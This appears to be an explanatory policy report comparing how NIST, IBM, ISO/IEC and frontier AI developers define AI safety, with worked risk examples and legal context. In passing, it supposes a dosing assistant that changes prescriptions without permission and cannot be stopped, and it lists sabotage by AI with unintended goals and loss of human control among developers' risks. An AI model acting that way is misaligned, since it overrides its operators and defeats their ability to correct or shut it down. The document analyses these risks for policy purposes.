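# Definitions of AI safety at NIST, IBM, CSET and other bodies, and what the differences mean for policy

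## What a definition of AI safety has to settle

AI safety is the usual name for the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. Standards bodies, companies, universities, government institutes and legislatures all use the phrase, but they have never agreed on a definition. For example, *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024), from the University of York, defines it as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". *The terminology of AI regulation* (Coleman, Baldridge and Demanuele), from the University of Toronto, describes it as a "field of research" that works to make AI systems behave safely and reliably. A hospital manager could use the York definition to ask whether the diagnostic software on a ward has AI safety, though the answer might be hard to find. The same question barely makes sense under the Toronto definition, which describes research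 rather than a property of software.

### Four things the phrase can name

According to a note in the *safety* entry of Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the word's meaning shifts gradually in "product safety" and completely in "workers safety" or "safety belt". "AI safety" is a similar compound, and people use it for at least four things.

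"AI safety" can refer to a property of a system, as in the question "is this model safe?" NIST, the American standards agency, uses this sense when it lists "safe" among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The term can also refer to a field of research. A definition of the field determines which projects belong to it, but not whether any particular product is safe.

The definition of AI safety also determines what an institute's staff work on. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* covered that change and a similar shift in Washington, and noted that a narrow reading of "safety" could leave out ethical concerns such as biased decisions.

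Finally, safety can be a legal trigger, meaning a term that imposes a duty when the facts fit it. A carmaker that wants approval to sell a driverless vehicle in the EU must show that the driving system is free of "unreasonable" safety risks to passengers and other road users. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets that test and defines "unreasonable", so a manufacturer's access to the market depends partly on that definition.

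### Five questions for comparing definitions

These definitions serve such different purposes that they are hard to compare by their wording alone. It is easier to ask the same questions about each one.

1. What does the definition define: a property, a field, a remit or a legal trigger?
2. Which harms count? Injury nearly always does. Discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to democratic institutions may or may not. The answer is the definition's harm scope.
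3. How severe must the harm be? Some definitions have a severity threshold, an amount of harm below which they do not apply, and others have none.
4. Which causes count?
5. Which systems does the definition cover: all AI, AI in certain products, or only the most capable general-purpose models?

A definition of AI safety can cover a wide range of harms. Coleman and colleagues point out that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used "AI safety" to describe standards against harms ranging from intellectual property violations to chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

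A definition of AI safety has to settle which causes of harm it covers. For example, a hospital might use an AI assistant to recommend drug doses. If the assistant misreads a patient's weight and recommends too much, that is an accident. If a nurse asks it for an untraceable lethal dose and it provides one, that is misuse, because a person is deliberately causing harm with a system that works as built. If an outsider tampers with its data so that it gives wrong doses, that is an attack on the system. If the assistant starts changing prescriptions without permission and its operators cannot stop it, they have lost control of it. The patient may suffer the same harm in every case, but a definition can cover only some of these causes.

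### Safety as freedom from unacceptable risk

Engineers had a working definition of safety long before modern AI. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) find no consensus on what a safe AI system is. They use the older engineering definition as a baseline for measuring how far the term has since spread to new and milder harms.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote the reference text, Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), for people who draft standards. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The first edition used "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", a phrase taken from a 1986 vocabulary, and the current guide treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. Habli's definition of AI safety adds "caused by the use of AI" to the first edition's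 wording.

In this tradition, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. In a guide to IEC 61508, its standard for the electronic systems that keep machinery safe, IEC (2004) gave the example of a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When an operator lifts the cover to clean the blade, an interlock cuts the motor and applies a brake. The operator might lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month, and if the interlock fails, the injury could be anything from a bruise to a lost hand. The worse the injury and the more frequent the exposure, the more reliable the interlock has to be. There is no severity threshold, so even a bruise counts, though less than a worse injury would.

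"Safe" also does not mean free of risk, though ISO/IEC say the public misunderstands it that way. They advise drafters to avoid the adjective where possible and state the objective instead, for example by writing "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". By that advice, a body drafting a document would do better to state what it wants to protect people from than to write "AI safety".

### A worked example

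ISO/IEC split the probability of harm into three parts: exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding the harm. Take an AI-guided cart in a warehouse, with invented numbers for each part. A worker crosses the cart's path 5,000 times a year. Once in 100,000 crossings the vision system fails to see the person. In one out of 250 such failures the person does not get clear in time and dies. The worker's yearly risk of death is then

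5,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/250 = 1/5,000.

Whether the cart is safe depends on the risk limit. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says a worker should face at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for society's benefit. In the warehouse, the cart's risk of 1 in 5,000 is well within the limit for workers. If the cart moved to the corridors of a care home, with the same software and a resident crossing its path just as often, the risk would still be 1 in 5,000. That is twice the limit for the public, so the cart would be unsafe there.

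HSE also has a lower threshold, one in a million, below which it regards a risk as broadly acceptable. To meet it through better vision alone, the cart would have to overlook a person no more than once in 20 million crossings.

Real inspectors would consider more than this arithmetic. HSE describes the limits as guidelines that "rarely bite", and it tolerates a risk between the upper and lower lines only if the operator has made it as low as is reasonably practicable. A risk of 1 in 5,000 is about four times the death rate in British construction in 1999/2000 (1 in 21,438), so the warehouse would probably have to improve its cart as well.

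### Who decides what is acceptable

The calculation does not determine where the limit should be. Guide 51 defines a tolerable risk as one that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society", and values differ between groups and change over time. One common argument for the higher limit at work is that workers get something in return. The National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, record the presumption that people who earn an income from a risky activity will accept more risk than people who gain little or nothing from it. Someone could reject that argument and still have the probabilities right.

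Regulators sometimes respond to public concern even when the measured risk is low. After four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, the British authorities proposed licensing commercial providers of adventure activities, though they acknowledged that the historic risk of death was low. Public consultation confirmed the demand for controls, and licensing began in 1996. Habli concludes that the people an AI system affects, or representatives they trust, should take part in deciding which risks are acceptable, because engineers have no special authority to decide that for others.

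The EU's rule for driverless vehicles bases its limit on a risk that society already tolerates. The Commission calls a risk unreasonable if it is higher than that of a human-driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, and suggests an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each on the road for ten hours a day, would operate for 3.65 million hours a year, so it could kill someone about every two years and nine months and still meet the criterion. This standard may be sensible, but it is also a moral choice, and a society that wanted machines to be much safer than human drivers would set a lower figure.

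### Why the setting matters

The cart example held the risk constant to isolate the effect of the limit, but in practice the risk would change too. Care-home residents move more slowly than warehouse staff. If they were twice as likely to die when the cart failed to detect them (one death in 125 failures), the risk would double to 1 in 2,500 with no change to the software. The IEC's guide states that nobody can determine safety without considering the whole system and its environment. For AI, Habli includes in that environment the other software and hardware, the physical surroundings, the people who use the system and the politics of introducing it, as when a hospital relies on a tool to make up for a staff shortage.

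Regulators already vary their requirements by setting. If a driverless car on an EU road is travelling 60 km/h faster than a vehicle that cuts in front of it, and its passengers are wearing seat belts, it must avoid the collision only if more than about 1.6 seconds remain before impact. For automated valet parking, where speeds stay at or below 30 km/h, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) removes that allowance and requires the car to avoid every collision with anyone or anything in its path.

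Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extended the argument to language models in March 2024, in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. In their best example, a phishing email is an ordinary message with a deadline and a link, and the malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model never sees. A model would therefore have to refuse to write ordinary emails in order to refuse phishing emails. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that some protective measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for content such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used.

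General-purpose models pose a more serious problem for the engineering definition. Under Guide 51, the assessor starts by identifying the likely users and the intended use. Habli observes that developers of general-purpose AI often avoid stating any particular purpose, and that businesses with a purpose in mind often lack the access to the model and its data needed to estimate the likelihood of harm. Without a stated use, the assessor has little basis for estimating either the likelihood or the severity of harm.

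### The harms and causes that engineers counted

Even engineering definitions of safety differ on which harms count. Guide 51 includes injury and damage to health, property and the environment. The IEC's 2004 guide covers harm to people, and counts damage to property or the environment only when it leads to people getting hurt. Fearnley and Habli add that assessors of human health have concentrated on bodily damage and severe psychological injury. On this view, a biased hiring tool or a leak of private messages would not make a system unsafe, however wrong it was. Habli wants his own definition of AI safety to include discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy too, while keeping the specialist methods that engineers developed for physical and psychological harm.

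The tradition covers harm caused by accidents, including those that happen without any fault in the machine, as when fog hides a pedestrian from a sensor. It also covers what ISO/IEC call "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means predictable human behaviour that the supplier did not intend, such as a child playing with a tool. In debates about AI, "misuse" usually means deliberate harm. Sabotage fell outside the tradition because the 2004 guide excluded precautions against unauthorised people from the scope of IEC 61508.

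That exclusion follows the basic distinction between safety and security. Habli treats unintended harm as a safety incident and malicious harm as a security event. The experts Axios consulted agreed that AI security means protecting models from threats such as hacks, data breaches and poisoning. If a criminal gets help from a chatbot that nobody has attacked, Habli's distinction makes this a security problem because the harm is intended, but the experts' definition doesn't clearly cover it.

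### When the definition is law

A legal definition determines who has a duty, who pays a penalty and what an agency may spend its budget on, so people with money at stake will contest its wording. The American dispute over benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, was partly about the word "safe". Federal law let the Occupational Safety and Health Administration set standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". The agency's policy was to presume that no level of exposure to a carcinogen is safe, and in 1978 it cut the workplace limit from 10 parts per million to 1. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a ruling against the new limit. Four of the justices reasoned that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", and that the agency first had to find a significant risk in the workplaces it wanted to regulate. Legislators who write about AI can avoid some disputes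 of this kind by replacing the adjective with something measurable, as California does when it defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it, but they then have to justify the threshold they chose.

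## NIST: safety as one characteristic of trustworthy AI

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and technical guidance. Its main guidance on AI risks is the voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST also houses the former AI Safety Institute, but the agency's Information Technology Laboratory led the work on the AI RMF.

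The AI RMF defines "safe" but not "AI safety", although NIST uses that phrase in passing. "Safe" is one of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and it applies to a wide range of systems. The *Executive Summary* (2023) defines AI broadly as any machine-based system that can produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives, which includes both spam filters and frontier models.

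### The wording, clause by clause

In the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), NIST writes that an AI system working "under defined conditions" should not "lead to a state" in which people's lives or health, property or the environment are "endangered". NIST took this wording, along with its definitions of reliability, accuracy and robustness, from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, a vocabulary of trustworthiness.

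The words "under defined conditions" limit what a safe system has to do. If the maker of the warehouse cart specifies dry floors, a top speed of 6 km/h and trained adult staff, a cart that endangers nobody in those conditions is safe in NIST's sense, even if it would hit a child in a shopping centre. Some limit is unavoidable because no machine is safe everywhere, but a manufacturer could define the conditions so narrowly that almost any product would pass. ISO and IEC reduce that problem in Guide 51 by telling assessors to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. The sentence NIST borrowed has no such requirement. NIST partly makes up for this under another characteristic, "valid and reliable", by saying that a robust system should minimise harm to people even in an unexpected setting.

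The phrase "lead to a state" means a system is unsafe if it creates danger, even if nobody gets hurt. If the cart fails to see a worker and the worker jumps clear, the near miss counts because the cart still put a life in danger. Taken literally, this is stricter than Guide 51, under which a product can be safe as long as the remaining risk is tolerable. Nearly every machine that moves endangers someone slightly, and NIST allows for that not in this sentence but later, in the instructions for testing.

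The clause also doesn't specify what causes the danger. If the hospital's dosing assistant misreads a patient's weight and recommends too much, the definition plainly applies. If a nurse asks it for an untraceable lethal dose, the definition applies only if the "defined conditions" include malicious users. NIST discusses misuse of a model under "secure and resilient", along with data poisoning. It treats loss of control more as a safety matter, because its practical approaches to AI safety include the ability to shut down or modify a system that deviates from its intended function.

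NIST's list of four protected things is close to the one in Guide 51. NIST does not specify whether "health" includes mental health. It also does not specify whether "property" includes money, so it is unclear whether a trading program that empties a customer's account is unsafe. NIST's list does not include privacy, reputation, liberty or equal treatment.

NIST's definition of safety sets no severity threshold, so it covers even a system that repeatedly causes minor property damage, such as scratching cars. However, NIST wants organisations to deal first and most thoroughly with risks of serious injury or death.

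### Where the other harms go

NIST addresses many harms that its definition of "safe" leaves out. The chapter *Framing Risk* (2023) begins with threats to civil liberties and rights, and NIST says that AI can harm individuals, groups, organisations, society and the planet. It divides these concerns among the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The examples in this table are invented, and all involve the same dosing assistant.

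| Characteristic | What it concerns | How the assistant could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Doing the intended job accurately and consistently | It works for adults but gives poor estimates for children |
| Safe | Danger to life, health, property or the environment | It recommends an overdose |
| Secure and resilient | Withstanding attacks and unexpected events | An outsider tampers with its data |
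| Accountable and transparent | Access to information about the system and its outputs | Patients never learn that software chose their dose |
| Explainable and interpretable | Understanding how and why it produced an output | A doctor cannot tell why it halved a dose |
| Privacy-enhanced | Protecting autonomy, identity and dignity | It reveals one patient's diagnosis to another |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Equality, equity and discrimination | It recommends too little pain relief for one ethnic group |

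The categories overlap. Under NIST's definition, bias is a safety problem only when it endangers life, health, property or the environment. When bias leaves patients with too little pain relief, the result is unfair and also damages their health, so it is a safety failure too. A biased hiring tool normally poses none of these dangers, so it can be unfair and still be safe.

NIST does not regard a safe but unfair system as good enough. It describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics" and treats validity and reliability as the base for all the others. It also warns that the characteristics can conflict. For instance, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse. NIST gives no formula for settling such conflicts and says the answer depends on the values at stake in each setting.

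The scope of a bill that borrows from the AI RMF depends on which term it uses. A requirement that AI be "trustworthy" would cover discrimination and loss of privacy, most of which would fall outside a requirement that AI be "safe" in NIST's sense.

### Who defines the conditions

The cart's manufacturer can define the conditions in a page or two. Defining them for a general-purpose model is much harder because, as Habli pointed out, its developer often states no particular purpose. NIST acknowledges that developers often lack information about how others will use their systems, and that a company deploying a model may not recognise risks specific to its own use.

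A developer can define the conditions itself, for example by prohibiting medical use in its terms of service, but people will ask medical questions anyway, and a definition that ignored them would have little to do with the model's real effects. Alternatively, each deployer can define the conditions. The hospital can specify its wards, its patients and the pharmacist who checks each dose, and then sensibly ask whether the assistant is safe there. On this approach, nobody can say whether a model is safe until somebody names a use, which puts NIST's wording close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety is not a property of a model alone.

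That is a problem for anyone who wants to regulate models before release. An assessor could still test a model across many plausible uses, but the result would largely depend on which uses the assessor chose.

### What an organisation has to do

The *AI RMF Core* (2023), the practical part of the framework, divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each function has numbered items that describe results to achieve.

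"Govern" concerns the organisation itself. The hospital's executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and its staff are supposed to work with a "safety-first mindset". The hospital also keeps an inventory of its AI systems and plans how to retire them safely.

Under "map", the hospital writes down what the assistant is for, who will use it, where, and what could go wrong. It records the limits of the assistant's knowledge and how staff will oversee it. In effect, the hospital is specifying the "defined conditions". It also estimates how likely and how large each impact would be, and decides how much risk it will tolerate. By the end, the hospital should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

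"Measure" contains the main safety item, Measure 2.6. The hospital regularly evaluates the assistant for the safety risks it mapped. Before deployment, it has to demonstrate that the assistant is safe, that the remaining risk is within the hospital's tolerance, and that the assistant can fail safely, especially when a case is beyond its knowledge limits. For a patient with a rare metabolic disorder, failing safely might mean that the assistant declines to recommend a dose and calls a pharmacist. The measurements should cover reliability, robustness, live monitoring and how fast staff respond to a failure. The requirement to fail safely goes further than the definition of "safe" because it applies when the system is operating outside the conditions it was built for.

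Under "manage", the hospital decides whether to deploy the assistant, and whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each important risk. It documents the risk that remains. It also makes someone responsible for switching the assistant off if its performance no longer fits its intended use, and tells the people affected about incidents.

NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance. It tells organisations to follow existing law and professional guidelines, and to define a "reasonable" tolerance where there are none. Where no rule sets a limit, two companies could buy the same warehouse cart and run identical tests, and only the one with the laxer tolerance could report that its cart meets Measure 2.6. NIST does say that where severe harm is happening or "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk, but it gives no figure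 for "catastrophic".

NIST states that the actions in its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) are not a checklist and that organisations may select among them. This flexibility suits a text that has to work for banks, farms and hospitals. However, a company could use the framework in good faith and leave out Measure 2.6, which covers safety evaluation, so a claim to follow the AI RMF conveys little by itself.

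### The generative AI profile

In July 2024 NIST added a companion document for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, or NIST AI 600-1. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the profile is a way to identify the risks particular to generative AI and choose actions against them.

The profile has twelve categories of risk. Some involve obvious physical danger, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and content that encourages violence. Others concern what the system produces or reveals: confabulation (confident false statements), obscene or abusive content, breaches of data privacy, and infringement of intellectual property. Four more cover harmful bias, information security, environmental impacts, and information integrity, which includes disinformation. The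 last two cover how people relate to the system, such as relying on it too much, and problems introduced by other suppliers' components.

These are risks of generative AI in general, so a long list does not by itself widen the meaning of "safe", but the profile's suggested actions imply a broader meaning than the definition does. Under Measure 2.6, the item on safety, NIST suggests checking training data for harmful bias, privacy violations and intellectual property infringement as well as for violent material and weapons information. In the AI RMF, most of those problems belong to characteristics other than safety. NIST may have grouped the checks for a practical reason, since a team already searching a dataset for one kind of problem might as well search for the rest.

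### How a voluntary text gains legal force

The OECD's policy database lists the AI RMF as non-binding, in an entry titled *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The simplest way to give the framework legal force is through a contract. If the hospital's agreement requires its supplier to follow the AI RMF and the supplier never tests for safety risks, the hospital may be able to sue for breach, although no law obliged the supplier to use the framework. Because NIST lets organisations choose which parts of the framework to apply, a careful buyer would name Measure 2.6 in the contract.

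A legislature can also reward companies for following the framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits certain intentional uses of AI, such as inciting people to harm themselves. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can escape liability if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, offered a similar defence to companies that found and cured a violation and otherwise complied with the latest AI RMF or a comparable framework. Colorado later postponed the act and reopened its terms, so companies there may no longer be able to rely on the defence as written in 2024.

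Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires those who use AI to control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy that takes account of the AI RMF or similar standards. California's SB 53 sets a lighter requirement, that large frontier developers explain how they incorporate national standards. An online guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, lists Virginia among the states that give credit for following the framework, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the Virginia bill in March 2025.

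Both the Texas and Colorado defences depend on how a company manages risk, and neither requires proof that its product was safe in NIST's sense. A Texas defendant will therefore probably argue about its testing records and internal reviews, and hardly at all about what "endangered" means. Courts will have to decide what it means to "comply" with a text that NIST says is not a checklist.

When a state law refers to the "latest version" of the NIST document, any change NIST makes to it also changes the conditions of the legal defence, without a vote in the state legislature. This gives state lawmakers and companies a reason to watch the revision now under way in Washington.

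### The revision

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan directs NIST to remove references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from the AI RMF, according to the text in ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

The AI RMF contains less of the material to be removed than the instruction implies. *Trump's Plan for AI*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation. The framework does address diversity. One of the six groups of items under "govern" begins with workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, and an item under "map" calls for demographic diversity among the people who assess a system's context. The nearest match for climate in the four functions is Measure 2.12, which concerns the environmental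 impact of training and running AI models.

Read literally, the instruction would not require a change to the definition of "safe", because the definition mentions none of the three topics. It does include "the environment", but that term also covers harms unrelated to climate change, such as chemical spills, and the wording comes from an international vocabulary that the White House does not control.

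The revision could still change how much protection the framework provides as a whole. NIST's definition of "safe" can be narrow because the framework covers bias and privacy under other headings. If the revisers took "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" to include the characteristic "fair, with harmful bias managed" and deleted it, the framework would no longer cover most discrimination. The instruction does not require this deletion, and discrimination is a different subject from workforce diversity, but the two are similar enough that the revisers could confuse them.

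In the summer of 2026 NIST was still offering version 1.0, with a notice that a revision was in progress. No revision appears to have come out by early December. NIST uses 1.1 for minor revisions and a new first digit for major ones, so the version number will give some idea of how it sees the changes. Separately, NIST had planned a formal review with input from the AI community by 2028. It has also kept building on the existing vocabulary, releasing a concept note in April 2026 for a profile on "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure".

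On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", or "SI". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. By the next day, NIST had retitled its AI topic page *Super intelligence*, but the page still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. In December, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still using "AI", and noted that "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. If the framework were renamed, anyone who understood the word in that sense would wrongly conclude that the framework did not apply to a hospital's dosing software.

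NIST's newer work on incidents covers more causes of harm than its definition of "safe" clearly does. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the report from a workshop NIST held in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. The report covers cyberattacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The misread weight, the nurse's lethal request and the tampered data could all be incidents in this sense, but only the misread weight is plainly a safety failure under the 2023 definition.

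## IBM and AI developers: company definitions

IBM defines AI safety much more broadly than NIST defines "safe". Its undated web article *What is AI safety?* describes AI safety as "practices and principles" that help people design and use AI so that it "benefits humanity and minimizes any potential harm or negative outcomes". Companies that build frontier models also speak of benefiting humanity, but the frameworks they use to decide whether to release a model cover only the gravest harms.

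### What IBM's definition covers

IBM defines AI safety as a set of practices, whereas NIST defines it as a property of an AI system. A hospital manager could use IBM's definition to ask whether the people who build and run a dosing assistant follow good practices, but not whether the assistant itself is safe. Those people include the hospital's own staff, because IBM's definition covers the use of AI as well as its design.

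IBM's definition also requires AI to do good, which the engineering definition does not. A warehouse cart that never leaves its charging dock endangers nobody, so it is safe under Guide 51, but it does not meet IBM's definition because it benefits nobody. The extra requirement makes IBM's definition hard to apply when a system does both good and harm. If the dosing assistant prevents ten overdoses a year and causes one, an engineer would ask whether the risk of that one overdose is tolerable. IBM requires both benefit and minimal harm, but does not say how to weigh them against each other.

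IBM's phrase "any potential harm or negative outcomes" sets no minimum severity and doesn't make clear which kinds of harm count. It covers a death, but it could also cover a rude reply from a chatbot or a job lost to automation. IBM partly clarifies the scope by naming six types of risk: bias, loss of privacy, loss of control, existential risk, malicious misuse and weak cybersecurity. Its examples range from a hiring tool that favours men to advanced AI that endangers humanity.

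Oddly, none of the six headings is for plain malfunction, the most familiar kind of engineering failure. If the dosing assistant misreads a patient's weight, nobody has attacked or misused it, its operators can still switch it off, and the error need not involve bias or a leak of personal data. IBM's definition is still broad enough to include the resulting overdose, and the company recommends testing AI for robustness.

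The breadth also makes statistics about AI safety hard to interpret. IBM cites a figure from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that only 3% of technical research focuses on making AI safer. IBM's own list of safety measures includes bias detection, explainable AI and encryption. Counting research on all of these would presumably give a higher figure.

### Security as part of safety, and apart from it

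IBM lists cybersecurity among the risks that call for AI safety measures. Its examples include data poisoning and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to do something its developer has restricted). But later on the same page, IBM calls AI safety and AI security "related but distinct". It says safety deals with "inherent issues and unintended consequences", while security protects AI systems from external threats such as cyberattacks.

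An outsider who tampers with the dosing assistant's data therefore causes a safety problem under IBM's list, but a security problem under its distinction between safety and security. The nurse who asks for an untraceable lethal dose is harder to classify. IBM's list includes malicious misuse, but under the distinction the request is neither a safety problem, because it isn't an inherent issue or an unintended consequence, nor a security problem, because the nurse hasn't attacked the system.

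The two passages are compatible if security is one way to achieve safety, since encrypting patient records helps prevent wrong doses whichever team does it. The inconsistency does little harm in an introductory article, but it would matter in a contract. If a supplier promised a hospital "AI safety measures as IBM defines them", the supplier could argue after a cyberattack that the promise didn't cover attacks, and the hospital could cite the same page to argue that it did.

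### An explainer on a site that sells governance software

IBM staff writer Amanda McGrath and staff editor Alexandra Jonker wrote the article as an introduction for general readers. It places IBM among the companies "at the forefront of AI safety efforts" but makes no commitments on IBM's behalf. It is somewhat out of date, since it uses the former names of the American and British AI Safety Institutes.

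IBM follows the article with links to watsonx.governance, its software for managing AI risks, and an invitation to book a demonstration. IBM has a commercial reason to prefer a broad definition. Few companies train frontier models, but any bank or employer that uses AI may have trouble with bias or privacy, and IBM sells products for those problems. This commercial interest does not make the definition wrong, because customers do have these problems.

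A companion article, *What is responsible AI?* (Stryker, 2024), offers a "general view" of its subject and refers readers to another page for IBM's own position. The AI safety article has no such notice, but it is the same kind of text, and a legislator who quoted it as IBM's policy would give it too much weight.

### IBM's own framework

IBM's Responsible Technology and Governance Framework has four "pillars" of trustworthy AI: transparency, fairness and human value alignment, robustness, and privacy. Safety is not one of them. IBM covers harmful actions under fairness and human value alignment, and cybersecurity threats under robustness. Robustness also includes accuracy, so the misread weight fits more clearly in this framework than among the article's six risks.

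None of IBM's pillars covers loss of control or existential risk. The nearest match is "human agency", one of three wider impacts that IBM considers. Another of the three, environmental sustainability, is missing from the article's list of risks.

IBM's tools are more specific than its principles. AI Fairness 360 is an open-source toolkit for measuring bias, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox helps developers test models against attacks. IBM has also built its Risk Atlas, a catalogue of AI risks, into watsonx.governance. An employer could use AI Fairness 360 to compare how often a hiring model recommends men and women, and an outside auditor could repeat the calculation. IBM's practice is therefore easier to check than its definition of AI safety, although the employer still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

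In 2024 IBM signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, where companies agreed to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. IBM's public response, *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025), describes governance that addresses "a wide spectrum of risks" and a four-step process for its Granite models, from preparing data to continuous feedback. It names no severe risk and no threshold that would stop a release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent AI evaluator METR, lists twelve developers with published frontier safety policies, including the start-up Magic but not IBM.

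### How frontier developers define the harms they manage

Three of the twelve policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The companies have revised all three since their first versions. Each company describes a level of harm and then names the model capabilities that could lead to it.

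| Company | Harm in question | Risks named |
|---|---|---|
| IBM (explainer) | "any potential harm or negative outcomes" | Bias, privacy, loss of control, existential risk, misuse, cybersecurity |
| Anthropic | The most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI with goals its developers did not intend, automated research |
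| OpenAI | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind | "severe harm", with a lower tier for harm that is "significant but not severe" | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and loss of human control |

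Only OpenAI gives figures for the harm itself. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls its plain meaning, and leaves the thresholds in California's law to separate compliance documents. Google DeepMind defines a "Critical Capability Level" as a level at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, but does not define "severe".

OpenAI uses much lower figures when it writes for regulators. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, drawn up to meet Californian and EU requirements, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. An attack that killed 500 people and injured few others would be well above that threshold but fall short of the "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI explains that the Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks, so its definitions may differ from the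 legal ones.

### From a level of harm to a test

A company cannot wait to see whether thousands of people die, so it tests models for capabilities that would make such an event more likely. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can measure it, the route to severe harm is plausible, and the potential harm is severe enough. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A biased hiring tool would fail several of these criteria, since employers discriminated long before frontier AI and can often correct an unfair decision.

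A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training trying to create a known threat. OpenAI then has to add safeguards before releasing the model. The "Critical" threshold includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that point OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

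Similar thresholds can give different results. One of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research is whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Google DeepMind asks whether a model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. A system that matched the researchers at four times their cost would meet Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google DeepMind's.

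Anthropic also has a test based on the speed of progress. Its February 2026 policy referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which could have meant twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers. After readers asked for clearer language, Anthropic specified in April that it meant the former. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Two years of progress in one would then be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). IBM's definition includes nothing measurable, so it could not be corrected in this way.

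### What an auditor could check

A definition like IBM's is easy to endorse, since hardly anyone opposes benefiting humanity and endorsing it requires no action. However, an auditor would have trouble showing that a company had failed to meet it. The company could produce a bias test and an ethics policy, and the definition doesn't specify how much is enough. Frontier developers use similarly broad language when they are not setting rules for themselves. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's leaders wrote that AI "should maximize human empowerment", which an auditor could not test either.

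A capability threshold can produce a definite finding. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had paused work on the model earlier, when it suspected that Astra had met the threshold.

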